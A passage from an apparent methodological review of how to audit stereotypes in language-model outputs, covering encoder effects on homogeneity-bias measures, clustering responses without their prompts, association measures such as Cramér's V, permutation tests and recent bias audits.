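Another result from the topic model fits this explanation. The five most common topics covered 70% of the texts about white Americans, 68% for African Americans, 57% for Asian Americans and 54% for Hispanic Americans, so texts about white Americans were the least varied by this measure. If they were really the most varied, one would expect them to be spread over more topics. Lee and colleagues took this as further evidence that the bias involves more than topics, which is also possible, because a model with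 only 15 topics could not detect finer differences within a topic.

### Measuring variety without an encoder

To avoid encoders, Lee and Lai asked GPT-4 to complete sentences with one word or expression, such as the sport that someone named Victoria or Tanisha is playing. They used 18 situations, including eating, commuting and reading, and 15 names for each of eight groups. They collected 6,000 completions for each situation.

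They then calculated the probability that two randomly chosen completions for a group would differ:

$$P_d = 1-\sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ is the share of completions that give answer $i$. If a model names three sports for one group in shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, the probability is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. If the shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, it falls to 0.34, because most pairs now contain the same sport.

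Lee and Lai found no consistent difference by race or gender in how varied the answers were. For commuting, GPT-4's answers were more varied for Black people than for white people (0.40 against 0.13), but for sports they were slightly less varied (0.67 against 0.72). Answers for men were less varied than those for women in nine situations, more varied in eight and about equal in one. They also found no consistent difference when they switched to GPT-3.5 or replaced the names with group labels, as in the earlier study.

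The results were very sensitive to wording. When Lee and Lai replaced "person" with "individual" in the prompts, they expected about 83% of the 72 group comparisons to reproduce the original effect within their margin of error, but only 7 did. They concluded that earlier findings of homogeneity bias might have come from the encoders.

The evidence is weaker for gender than this conclusion suggests. In a pilot study with eight topics, such as hobbies, jobs and food, men's answers were more varied than women's on every topic. Men's answers were also consistently more varied when the main prompts were more general. Neither result involved an encoder, and both point to real homogeneity bias about women.

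The estimates were also imprecise. With group labels, the average difference between white and Asian Americans was 5.27 standard deviations, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.14 to 10.68, so the result neither establishes a consistent difference nor rules one out. One-word answers also exclude most of what could make two stories alike, including plot, tone and sentence structure. Lee and Lai acknowledge that homogeneity bias might be stronger in longer texts.

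Lee and Jeon kept the longer texts but avoided encoders by measuring how predictable each next word was. In GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.2, words were more predictable in stories about Black people and in stories about women. Because no encoder scored the stories, this suggests that those two models have a homogeneity bias of their own. In some models, however, the difference went the opposite way. The differences in GPT-4 Turbo also did not grow over each story's 50 tokens, although Lee and colleagues had expected the bias to build up in longer texts.

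If this method found no difference between two groups, that would not prove that the encoder had caused the difference in their similarity scores, because the two methods measure different things. A model that is equally likely to write "kind" or "gentle" is as uncertain as one that is equally likely to write "surgeon" or "soldier", but the second choice leads to much more varied stories. Texts about women could therefore be closer in meaning than texts about men even if the model was just as uncertain about each word.

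### The same texts in several encoders

Removing the words that identify a group can help separate the explanations, as can repeating the analysis with other encoders. Lee and colleagues had already done both with their ChatGPT texts.

Removing all words that signalled race or gender hardly changed the differences by race. The difference went from 0.33 to 0.34 for African Americans and from 0.31 to 0.28 for Asian Americans, and stayed at 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. The gender difference roughly doubled, from 0.037 to 0.073. It should have shrunk if the encoder had judged texts about women to be alike because they contained words like "she" and "woman". These results count against the explanation that the encoder was simply reacting to explicit race and gender words. It could still have reacted to less direct cues. For example, one of the topics in the texts included the words "Maria" and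 "salsa", which an encoder could associate with Hispanic people.

The researchers also encoded the original texts in seven ways, using two layers each of BERT and RoBERTa (a retrained version of BERT) and three Sentence-BERT models. The table gives some of the differences, measured in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean texts about the first group are more alike.

| Encoding | African American vs white | Hispanic vs white | Hispanic women vs men | White women vs men |
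|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, second-to-last layer | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.0002 |
| BERT, third-to-last layer | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.021 |
| RoBERTa, second-to-last layer | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, third-to-last layer | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.095 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.004 |
| all-distilroberta-v1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.27 | −0.035 |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.17 | −0.040 |

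The differences by race had the same direction in all seven encodings, so no single encoder was responsible for them, but their size depended on the encoder. The largest difference for each of the three minorities came from all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder in which Nicolas and Caliskan looked for stereotypes. The Hispanic difference was more than twice as large with that encoder as with the main BERT encoding.

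For white Americans, even the direction of the gender difference changed with the encoder. RoBERTa placed texts about white women closer together than texts about white men, while two of the Sentence-BERT models did the reverse. The pattern for Asian Americans was similar. An auditor who used only one of these encoders could have reported either result, depending on which one they chose.

The auditor could not have detected the encoder's effect from statistical significance. The study compared nearly 13 million pairs of texts, so even tiny differences easily reached significance. The gender difference for white Americans was highly significant in one direction with RoBERTa and in the opposite direction with all-MiniLM-L12-v2. These tests estimate how much a result might change with another sample of texts, not with another encoder. They also tend to overstate certainty here because each text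 appears in 499 pairs, so the pairs are far from independent.

Agreement among the seven encodings is also weaker evidence than it looks, since they come from only five models, all of BERT's generation. If these models share a bias about race, repeating the analysis across them will reproduce that bias. Adding an encoder from a different model family would strengthen the check.

A more direct test would change only the group named in each text. Researchers could take ChatGPT's texts about white Americans, replace the identifying words with those for African Americans, and encode both versions. The stories would be as varied as before, so any increase in similarity would have to come from the encoder. If the swap raised similarity by 0.10 standard deviations, for instance, the encoder could plausibly account for about a third of the original difference of 0.33. If the swap barely raised similarity,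 the encoder's handling of group words would be an unlikely cause of that difference. People could then rate how similar the stories are with the identifying words hidden, which could show whether readers would notice the remaining difference.

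## What can clusters formed without the prompts show?

The homogeneity studies encoded whole stories, which often contained words that revealed who they were about. The taxonomy study encoded only short responses such as "friendly" or "well-heeled". Nicolas and Caliskan acknowledged that the resulting clusters show what kinds of things a model says about people, but not which people it says them about.

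### What the clustering left out

The clustering left out both the groups and how often the models gave each response. The researchers restored the frequencies when they used the finished clusters to code all the responses, including repeats. An auditor can restore the groups in the same way, because the auditor knows which prompt produced each response. The caveat therefore applies to forming the clusters, not to later counting how often each one occurs for nurses and for bankers.

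Without that count, the clusters still show where differences are possible. A model that never mentions health cannot mention it more often for one group than for another. But a dimension's share of all responses reveals little about its share for any one group. With two equally represented groups, a dimension that makes up 10% of all responses can make up at most 20% for either group. With the 86 groups in the ChatGPT analysis, a dimension could account for all responses about one group and still make up only about 1.2% of the total.

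In the dictionary coding, membership of other social groups made up 2.2% of ChatGPT's responses, and deviance made up 2.5%. These small dimensions still distinguished two of the groups, with ChatGPT describing gay people more in terms of group membership and heterosexual people more in terms of being "average" or "normal".

### Two models with identical clusters

Imagine two models that each give 50 one-word answers about women and 50 about men, using only the words "warm" and "capable".

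| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 "warm" | 50 "capable" | 50 "warm", 50 "capable" |
| Model 2 | 25 "warm", 25 "capable" | 25 "warm", 25 "capable" | 50 "warm", 50 "capable" |

Model 1 stereotypes as strongly as possible, and model 2 does not stereotype at all. Both produce the same two words with the same total frequencies, so their clusters and counts are identical. A third model that called only men warm and only women capable would also look the same. No encoder, however accurate, could tell these models apart, because its input does not include whether each word described a man or a woman.

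The share of cluster $c$ in all the answers is an average of its shares in the groups:

$$P(c)=\sum_g P(g)\,P(c\mid g)$$

Here $P(g)$ is the proportion of answers about group $g$, and $P(c\mid g)$ is the proportion of those answers that fall in cluster $c$. For "warm", model 1 gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and model 2 gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. A stereotype is a difference in $P(c\mid g)$ between groups, which the average does not reveal.

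### Words that change meaning with the group

Adding the groups after clustering does not recover meanings that depend on the group. The word "conservative" probably refers to politics when a model applies it to Republicans, but it may mean "cautious" when applied to accountants. The encoder gives the word the same vector in both cases, so both answers go into the same cluster. If that cluster is about beliefs, the audit will overstate how often the model mentions accountants' politics.

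The social meaning of a word can also depend on the group. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 describe imaginary people from 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. Words such as "strength" and "resilience" were typical of the descriptions of Black women. These words sound like praise, but they belong to the "strong Black woman" stereotype, which earlier research has linked to psychological distress and poor health. In a description of a white man, "strong" may refer only to his build.

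Word lists have the same limitation. Cheng and colleagues also counted words from published lists of stereotypes about Black and white Americans. GPT-3.5's descriptions of white people contained more words from the list about Black Americans than its descriptions of Black people did. That list includes words like "tall" and "athletic", which the model also used for white people.

Linking words to groups solves part of the problem, since it would show that a model uses "resilient" mostly to describe Black women. But if a word appears equally often for two groups and has a different meaning for each, neither clusters nor counts will show the difference. The auditor then needs to read the surrounding sentence or ask the model a follow-up question about what the word meant.

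### Definitions that look like stereotypes

The taxonomy study's prompts used "wealthy" as one of the terms for rich people. One cluster of ChatGPT's responses, labelled "Wealth", included "opulent", "rich-looking" and "well-heeled". Describing millionaires as "rich-looking" adds little to the prompt, but describing Jewish people that way repeats an old stereotype. Because the prompts are left out, both answers have the same vector and fall in the same cluster.

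Definitional answers also make the results depend on which groups the researchers choose. The 87 categories included Catholics, Muslims, Hindus, Buddhists and atheists, and another cluster contained "devout" and "bible-believing". An audit with fewer religious groups would probably find less content about beliefs, even if the model described each group as before.

An auditor has to know which group a description refers to in order to tell a definition from a stereotype. Pan, Raj and Zhu (2026), in *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations*, had language models write stories about characters of different genders, races and religions, and extracted short descriptions of each character. They used a sentence encoder to merge descriptions with similar meanings and then looked for the ones linked to particular identities. Finally, the language model Qwen3-32B removed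 descriptions that apply by definition to only one identity, such as "female" for women. It was right in 98 of 100 cases that the researchers had labelled by hand.

However, that test is narrow. "Meditates" for Buddhists and "devout" for Christians both passed the filter and were among the strongest associations in the study. Neither word is exclusive to its group, but each is close to what the group's name already implies. Judging whether either word is a stereotype requires considering it together with the group, so the word's vector alone is not enough.

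### What an encoder cannot do without the group

Leaving out the group also protects the audit, because an encoder that never receives the group cannot apply its associations with that group. This avoids the problem OpenAI's researchers had when they used GPT-4o as a judge and named the groups in its instructions.

If a model describes two groups with the same words at the same rates, the clusters will therefore show no difference between the groups, however biased the encoder is. There is also a limit when the words differ. Let $a_w$ and $b_w$ be the shares of responses about groups A and B that consist of the word $w$. The overall difference in wording is

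$$D=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_w |a_w-b_w|,$$

which is 0 if the two groups get the same words equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Calculating $D$ from clusters instead of words can never give a larger number, because merging words can cancel differences but cannot create them.

For example:

| | "kind" | "gentle" | "smart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Group B | 30% | 40% | 30% |

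The difference in wording is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) = 0.2. If the encoder puts "kind" and "gentle" in one cluster, both groups have 70% in that cluster and the difference disappears. If it puts each of the three words in its own cluster, the difference stays at 0.2.

Even with this limit, auditors can misinterpret the result. For example, an encoder might place "gentle" in a cluster that the auditors label "weakness". The audit might then report weakness in 20% of the responses about group A and 40% of those about group B. The 20-point gap would be no larger than the real difference in wording, but it would be mislabeled as a difference in weakness.

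The protection also depends on encoding each response separately. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini and Llama received only word associations and had to guess which of two groups, such as Republicans and Democrats, they came from. Their accuracy was moderate when people had produced the associations and much higher when language models had. If an auditor encoded all 50 characteristics from a prompt as one text, the combination could reveal the group even though most of the words would not on their own.

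### How much does the choice of encoder still matter?

Encoding answers without their prompts keeps the group out of the vectors, even when the audited model is also the encoder. If a researcher encodes "friendly" on its own with Llama 3, the vector contains nothing about the prompt that produced the answer. Only hidden states recorded while the model was answering would include the group. Llama 3's associations with nurses or bankers therefore cannot directly affect how it codes a single word. Bias can enter only through the way the encoder arranges the trait words themselves.

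That arrangement can still reflect social groups. For example, an encoder might place "gossipy" close to "nurturing" because writers often use both for women, and "gossipy" might then count as warmth. A separate encoder helps only if it has not learned the same association. Using one makes no difference in the example of "warm" and "capable", where adding the groups would reveal the stereotype. For one-word answers, linking the words to the groups matters more than which model produced the vectors.

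### Why long answers are different

A longer answer may reveal the group even when the encoder does not receive the prompt, because it may contain names, pronouns, or details such as a mosque or a wheelchair.

Names alone have a large effect on how similar two embeddings are. *What is in a name?* (Manchanda and Shivaswamy, 2025) compared three very short stories. In one, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In another, Jelani does the same. In the third, Alejandro hunts the injured bird and eats it. Thirteen of 14 encoders placed the two Alejandro stories closer together than the two stories about feeding the bird. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the cosine similarity was 0.853 for the two stories with the same name and 0.660 for the two with the same plot.

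The example exaggerates the effect of the name, because the two Alejandro stories also share the phrase "the injured bird", while the Jelani story says "the wounded bird". The researchers avoided this problem in a second experiment by making 20 versions of each film summary that differed only in the names of people and countries. If names had no effect, the versions would have a cosine similarity of 1 with each other. The average was 0.706 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2, 0.774 for all-mpnet-base-v2, and 0.885 for the least affected encoder, which was from Google.

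Traces like these can determine the clusters. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) ran k-means on a mixture of US senators' tweets and summaries of bills. Some clusters consisted almost entirely of tweets or almost entirely of bill summaries, although both sources covered subjects such as immigration. In a bias audit, the social group could have the same effect as the source. If stories about Maria fell into one cluster and stories about Emily into another, the clusters would match the groups almost perfectly, even if the stories had the same plots.

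However, a trace of the prompt can also be the bias the auditor is looking for. *Unequal Voices* (Ghosal, Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) had four models write about people in everyday settings, such as a doctor's appointment or a conversation about holiday plans. When Google's Gemma 3 played a cisgender man (one who is not transgender), it wrote about a small family gathering. When it played a gay man, it wrote about an aunt who had asked whether his boyfriend was "just a friend".

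Either answer would be reasonable on its own, but the models repeatedly turned to discrimination and family conflict when they portrayed queer people, even though the prompts did not ask about either. Clusters that separate these stories from the others reflect a real difference in content, not just a reaction to a name.

### Can the group be predicted from the embedding?

An auditor can test whether the vectors contain traces of the prompt:

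1. Encode every answer without its prompt.
2. Train a classifier to predict the social category from the vectors of some of the answers.
3. Test it on the rest, making sure that answers to the same prompt are not in both sets.
4. Compare its accuracy with guessing, which would be right half the time for two equally common groups.

Accuracy close to chance suggests that the clusters cannot simply be tracking the groups. If accuracy is high, they could be, but this does not show whether the accuracy comes from a name, a writing habit or a stereotype. To find out, the auditor can train a second classifier on the words themselves and inspect the words it relies on most.

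Wang, Clark and Peña (2026), in *Equitable Intelligence in Practice*, tested whether three open models treated library users differently. They sent the models emails that differed in the sender's name and used word-based classifiers to try to predict the sender's sex and ethnicity from the replies. They found no detectable difference by ethnicity. Replies differed by sex for one model in one of two settings, because of a salutation. A classifier can therefore detect the group from a form of address even when the advice is the same. Replies with indistinguishable wording may also differ in accuracy.

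The type of classifier also matters, because a linear classifier, which separates groups with a flat boundary, can miss patterns that a more flexible one finds. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026) measured how well both kinds could recover the language of Swiss court summaries from their vectors, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Both scored 0.999 at first. After the researchers removed the linear traces of language, the linear classifier scored 0.577, but the flexible one still scored 0.923.

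An auditor using only a linear test would have concluded that the language was almost undetectable. But the remaining traces of language did not prevent comparisons by content. When the researchers searched for the same summary in another language, the correct one was among the top ten results 97% of the time, up from 49% before the removal. A successful classifier therefore shows that the embeddings contain information about the group, but not that k-means used it to form the clusters.

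### Masking the words that reveal the group

The simplest remedy is to mask names, pronouns and group labels before encoding, for example by replacing them with "the person". Manchanda and Shivaswamy used language models to remove names because in early trials the models were more accurate than software designed to find names. Removing the names improved results on two practical tasks.

Masking identity terms rarely removes every trace of the group being described. Cheng and colleagues deleted names, pronouns and explicit references to gender and ethnicity from their descriptions, yet classifiers distinguished the groups with an accuracy of 0.96 for GPT-4 and 0.92 for GPT-3.5. These figures are less impressive than they look because each classifier had to separate one group from all the others. With five equally common ethnic groups, a classifier that always predicted "not this group" would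 be right 80% of the time. Still, words such as "hijab", "braids" and "almond-shaped" remained in the texts and would help any classifier. Ghosal and colleagues also removed identity terms, and their classifier still recognised stories about queer people more often than other stories in nearly every comparison.

The prompt affects how much of the output an auditor has to mask. According to *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), models used fewer stereotyped words, such as "heritage" and "culture" for non-white people, when the prompt indicated the group through a name or took the form of an interview. An auditor who changes the prompt in this way has less to mask, but is also measuring how the model responds to a subtler cue.

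Too much masking can hide the bias. In the stories about queer people, the models often mentioned pronouns and misgendering unprompted. Deleting every word related to gender would remove this pattern. A reasonable rule is to mask what the prompt supplied, such as the name and the group label, and keep what the model added.

Removing the group from the vectors is riskier than removing it from the text. Fan and colleagues used LEACE, which makes the smallest change to the vectors that leaves no linear relationship with a chosen label. When they used it to remove the documents' source, the clusters matched the documents' subjects better with all ten encoders. But they warned that LEACE can also distort content related to the label. In a biased model, the content of the outputs is related to the group, so LEACE can distort the differences an audit is meant to find.

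In the "warm" and "capable" example, model 1 uses "warm" for every woman and "capable" for every man, so the difference between the average vectors for women and men equals the difference between the vectors for the two words. LEACE would remove that difference and give both words the same vector, which would hide the strongest possible stereotype. For model 2, the averages are already equal, so LEACE would change nothing. An auditor could reduce the risk of erasing a stereotype by fitting LEACE to pairs of sentences that differ only in the group, such as "she is warm" and "he is warm", and applying the same change to the model's answers.

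## How can the prompt be brought back into the analysis?

The simplest repair leaves the clustering unchanged. The auditor encodes and clusters the responses without their prompts, assigns each response its cluster's code, and only then looks up which group the response described, so the encoder still never receives the group. Counting the codes for each group produces a contingency table with a row for each group and a column for each code.

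### Measuring the link between group and code

Cramér's V summarises a contingency table in one number, from 0 (the codes do not depend on the group) to 1 (the strongest possible dependence). It uses the chi-squared statistic, which compares each observed count $O$ with the count $E$ that one would expect if group and code were unrelated:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{g,c}\frac{(O_{gc}-E_{gc})^2}{E_{gc}},\qquad V=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n\,\min(r-1,\,k-1)}}$$

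Here $n$ is the number of responses, $r$ the number of groups and $k$ the number of codes. Mutual information measures the same link in bits, as the amount by which knowing the group reduces uncertainty about the code:

$$I=\sum_{g,c}P(g,c)\,\log_2\frac{P(g,c)}{P(g)\,P(c)}$$

In the "warm" and "capable" example, every expected count is 25. Model 1 has counts of 50 and 0, so each of the four cells adds 25²/25 = 25 to chi-squared, and V is √(100/100) = 1. Model 1's mutual information is 2 × 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit, because the group fully determines the word. Both measures are 0 for model 2, even though the two models cannot be told apart from the clusters alone.

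| | Women | Men | V | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 "warm" | 50 "capable" | 1 | 1 bit |
| Model 2 | 25 "warm", 25 "capable" | 25 "warm", 25 "capable" | 0 | 0 bits |
| A milder stereotype | 30 "warm", 20 "capable" | 20 "warm", 30 "capable" | 0.2 | 0.03 bits |

Neither measure shows the direction of a stereotype. A model that called only men warm would score the same as model 1, so an audit should also report each group's shares.

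Both measures are also too high in small samples. When there is no real difference, chi-squared still averages about $(r-1)(k-1)$. With two groups of 50 responses spread over all 59 clusters, V would be around √(58/100) = 0.76 by chance alone. With 5,000 responses per group, it would be around 0.08. An auditor can use a version of V that corrects for this, or compare V with its value when responses are assigned to the groups at random.

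### What the taxonomy study found about particular groups

Nicolas and Caliskan linked content to groups through their dictionary codes instead of the clusters. They analysed the codes with mixed regression models, which in simplified form look like this:

$$y_{td}=\mu_d+u_{c(t)}+\varepsilon_{td}$$

The prevalence $y$ of dimension $d$ for a term $t$, such as "millionaire", depends on the dimension's overall average $\mu_d$, a shift $u$ shared by all terms for the same category, and random variation $\varepsilon$.

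The main tests compared the averages $\mu_d$ and showed, for example, that ability is more prevalent than health across all the groups. They did not examine whether sociability is more prevalent for women than for men.

For that kind of comparison, the paper gives profiles of selected groups in ChatGPT's answers. ChatGPT wrote more about sociability when describing women and more about assertiveness when describing men, although it described both groups as similarly high in sociability. The differences between gay and heterosexual people in group membership and deviance also come from these profiles. ChatGPT often wrote about emotion when describing poor people, and it described them more negatively than rich people on most dimensions.

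Nicolas and Caliskan presented these profiles as illustrations, without a significance test for each pair of groups. The profiles also come from GPT-3.5 Turbo as it was in July 2024, so they are not evidence about current chatbots.

### When is it fair to test on the same responses?

An auditor can often use the same responses to form the clusters and to compare the groups. If the group labels played no part in the clustering, shuffling them gives a fair test:

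1. Calculate V, or the gap in one dimension, with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the lists of responses, keeping each list whole.
3. Calculate the same quantity again.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and find how often the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one.

That proportion is the p-value. If the group made no difference to the answers, the real labels would be one of many equally likely arrangements. The clusters stay the same in every shuffle because the clustering algorithm never used the labels. The test also accounts for the inflation of V in small samples, because V is inflated in the shuffled tables too.

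Keeping lists whole matters because the words in a list are not independent. A model that has just written "friendly" may be more likely to continue with "outgoing", and one unusual term can lead to a whole list of similar words. Suppose the words in a list have a correlation of just 0.1 in whether they concern sociability. With 50 words per list, this multiplies the variance of a group's average by 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. Sixteen lists then contain 800 words but only about as much information as 136 independent words. Shuffling single words would ignore this correlation and produce p-values far too small.

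Shuffling whole lists also shows when an audit has too little data. With three lists per group, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, and swapping the two groups gives the same V, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, however different the lists are. The taxonomy study had about 16 terms per category, which allows around 600 million arrangements for a pair of categories.

If the prompts also vary in setting, the auditor should shuffle labels only among prompts with the same setting. Otherwise a difference between family dinners and job interviews could look like a difference between women and men. The auditor also has to correct for the number of comparisons when making many of them. Testing 87 categories on 14 dimensions takes 1,218 tests, and about 61 of them would pass the 5% threshold by chance.

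### Choices that spoil the test

The shuffle test assumes that the auditor settled the codes before looking at the groups. The taxonomy study chose 59 clusters using measures of fit that depended only on the responses, so this choice would not bias a later comparison of groups.

Suppose an auditor tried every number of clusters from 2 to 60 and reported the one with the largest gap between women and men. If the 59 tests were independent and each used a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false positive would be $1-0.95^{59}$, or about 95%. The tests use the same responses, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above 5%.

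Naming the clusters can cause the same problem. The taxonomy study gave several clusters the same label, so the labels determined which counts to add together. A cluster around "supportive" might reasonably count as sociability or as morality. If the auditor decides between them after noticing that the cluster is more common for women, the total for sociability depends on the gap the auditor wants to test.

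A computer can repeat an automatic choice within each shuffle, for example by trying all 59 numbers of clusters and keeping the largest gap. Comparing the largest gap in the real data with the largest gaps from the shuffles makes the test fair again. A researcher's judgement about names is much harder to repeat thousands of times, so choices that depend on it need new data.

### Splitting the responses

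*How to make causal inferences using texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2022) recommends randomly dividing the texts into a training set and a test set. Researchers can revise, name and check their categories in the training set as often as they like. They then fix the categories and apply them once to the test set, to see whether a difference also appears in texts that were not used to develop the categories.

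They also describe a problem that remains even when nobody uses the treatment labels. In a hypothetical experiment with four people, two would write about candidates' morals if treated and about taxes if not. The other two would write about polarisation if treated and about immigration if not. If only the first two are treated, the texts cover only morals and immigration. If one person from each pair is treated, all four topics appear. An algorithm could therefore find two categories in one run of the experiment and four in another.

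Clustering only the responses does not solve this problem, because the groups still influence which responses there are to cluster. The shuffle test is still a valid test of whether there is any difference between groups, because if the group has no effect, the responses and their clusters would have been the same under any labelling. Estimating the size of a difference in a particular category is harder, because another run might not produce that category. If the categories are fixed using separate data, the estimate refers to the same category in every run.

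Using the test set only once can force researchers to run a new experiment. In an experiment described in Egami and colleagues' 2018 preprint, 1,000 people read about a man convicted of entering the United States illegally. Some read that he had served time for a violent crime, others that he had never been in prison, and all explained what the government should do with him. After applying their topics to the test set, the researchers realised that some labels were inaccurate. Relabelling the topics then would have defeated the purpose of the split, so they ran a new experiment with another 1,000 people. This time, two researchers labelled the topics independently and agreed on the labels before opening the test set.

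Splitting also leaves fewer responses for each step. New data are easier to collect when the subject is a language model, but running the same prompts again at a temperature of 0 would return nearly the same lists. An auditor who wants fresh evidence needs new terms or prompts. All the responses to one term should go into the same half, or the two halves will share the quirks of individual lists.

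The split is essential when the tool that proposes categories is given each text's group. Modarressi, Spiess and Venugopal (2025), in *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text*, use language models to suggest systematic differences between two groups of texts. A model can always suggest some difference, so they test its suggestions on separate texts and use human labels to check claims about what the differences mean.

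### Comparing clusters instead of groups

Splitting the data does not help researchers determine whether the clusters really differ from each other. If they divide 100 people into a taller half and a shorter half, the average heights will differ even if people do not fall into two natural types. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) calls testing for such a difference "double dipping", because the clustering creates the difference that the test then finds.

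In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) simulated 100 points from a single cloud and used an algorithm to divide them into three clusters. Ordinary tests reported differences between the clusters far too often. The same happened when they formed clusters on one half of the data and tested on the other, because they had to assign the new points to clusters by position, which separated the groups again. To correct for this, they calculate a p-value by comparing the observed difference only with data that would have produced the same clusters. Chen and Witten (2022) developed a similar correction for k-means in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*.

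A comparison of women and men does not need this correction, since the prompts define the groups, not the clustering algorithm. The problem arises again if the auditor tests whether one cluster is more positive than another. An encoder's vectors may partly reflect how positive a word is, so k-means may have separated the words on that basis.

### Embedding the prompt and the response together

If an auditor adds the groups only after clustering, "conservative" stays in one cluster whether it describes Republicans or accountants. The auditor could instead encode the group and the response as one text, such as "a conservative accountant". This gives the encoder the context it needs to put the word in different clusters when it means "cautious" and when it means "right-wing".

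However, encoding the prompt and output together also allows the encoder's associations with the group to change the codes. If the encoder places "an assertive woman" closer to "bossy" than it places "an assertive man", the audit will show a difference even when the model used the same word for both. Separate encoding prevents this because the difference between the groups' codes can never exceed the difference in the wording of their outputs.

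The group name can even determine the clusters completely. Model 2 describes women and men identically, but joint encoding turns its answers into "warm woman", "capable woman", "warm man" and "capable man". If k-means forms two clusters and gender affects the vectors more than the trait does, one cluster will contain the women and the other the men. V is then 1 for model 2, as it is for model 1.

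*The Confounder Trap* (2026) discusses a related problem in studies of how a feature of a text affects its readers. Researchers may use embeddings to find texts that differ in this feature but are otherwise similar. The comparison works only if texts with and without the feature are both possible at any given value of the embedding. If the embedding reveals the feature, no comparable texts are left. Joint encoding risks the same failure in an audit, because descriptions of nurses might never lie close enough to descriptions of bankers to share a cluster.

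Shuffling the labels after joint encoding is not a valid test, because the labels helped to form the clusters. The auditor would have to attach the shuffled groups to the responses, then encode and cluster everything again for each shuffle. For model 2, the shuffled data would also produce a V of 1, showing that the result came from the encoder. But the same would happen for model 1, so the test would miss an extreme stereotype.

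A safer compromise is to give every response the same neutral context, such as "a person who is broke". This could help an encoder represent the word as being about money without including the person's group in the input. It does not help with "conservative", whose meaning depends on the group. For a small number of such words, people can read the prompt and the response together.

### Recent audits that keep the link

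Several audits from 2026 connect groups and content from the start, but only one of the three below uses an encoder. After merging similar traits from the models' stories with a sentence encoder, Pan and colleagues calculated a distinctiveness score for each trait $Y$ and group $A$:

$$S(Y,A)=\frac{n_A(Y)-\min_i n_{B_i}(Y)}{N_A}$$

Here $n_A(Y)$ is the number of trait lists for group $A$ that include the trait, $N_A$ is the total number of lists for that group, and the minimum is the lowest count among the other groups. They kept a trait if its score was above zero and it was unevenly distributed across the groups according to a chi-squared test.

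Using the minimum makes this a weak criterion when there are more than two groups. Suppose four religions have 100 lists each, and a trait appears in 30, 29, 28 and 5 of them. The first three religions get positive scores, between 0.23 and 0.25, so the trait counts as distinctive of each, even though the main pattern is that it is rare for the fourth.

Pan and colleagues also checked by hand how the encoder merged traits in a sample of 50 stories. It never merged traits with different meanings (a homogeneity of 1), but it left some traits with the same meaning separate (a completeness of 0.89). Such errors can make a difference in vocabulary look like a difference in content, but they do not hide differences in content.

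Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) introduced the Persona Brainstorm Audit, whose prompt names no group, in *When LLMs Imagine People*. They asked 12 models to invent "20 diverse user profiles" at a time, each with a gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, occupation and other attributes. From the resulting 120,000 profiles, they calculated V for pairs of attributes such as gender and occupation. Because V is hard to compare between tables of different sizes, they rescaled it so that a value above 1 means a very large association.

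GPT-5's rescaled score was 1.07 for gender and occupation but 0.40 for gender and education. Newer models were not consistently less biased. The average score over 16 pairs of attributes was 0.68 for GPT-4o and 0.95 for GPT-5.

The models filled in named fields, so there was no free text to cluster, but the researchers still had to merge thousands of different values. They used GPT-5 to do this and then had people check the categories. GPT-5 was also one of the audited models, so it coded some of its own outputs. Broad categories can hide a stereotype here too. Nurses and doctors were both coded as "healthcare", so a model that made women nurses and men doctors would show no difference within that category. The 20 profiles in one answer are also not independent, especially when the prompt asks for diversity, so a shuffle test would have to keep them together.

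*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these audits, covered 23 models and 10 languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as being non-binary or having a low income, and one of 36 situations. The models wrote about 650,000 stories. Three smaller language models then coded each story for 19 attributes, choosing each value from a fixed list or answering "unknown" if the story gave no clear evidence.

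Le Jeune and colleagues first tested whether two attributes were related at all, using a version of V that corrects for small samples. They then looked for specific pairs of values with a lift of at least 2:

$$\mathrm{Lift}(a,b)=\frac{P(b\mid a)}{P(b)}$$

A lift of 2 means value $b$ is twice as common in stories with value $a$ as in stories overall. All 23 models linked non-binary characters to the arts and creative industries, and 10 linked high incomes to being Jewish. The researchers asked 247 people in the UK which associations reinforced harmful stereotypes, and 118 of the 784 associations found across languages met their threshold for harm.

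The lift threshold can miss stereotypes about common traits. If 60% of all characters have a trait, its lift cannot exceed 1/0.6 = 1.67, even if every character in one group has it. The coding models also received the whole story, including the group, so their own associations could affect the values they assigned. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that uneven use of "unknown" could by itself create false associations. If the coding models often failed to label characters as cisgender, for instance, transgender characters would make up too large a share of the labelled ones. The researchers found no such imbalance, but they checked only English and French stories.

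### Checking the codes by hand

Any of these designs can precisely measure the wrong thing, so an audit still needs people to code a sample of responses blind. The sample should include enough responses about each group to show whether coding errors differ between groups.

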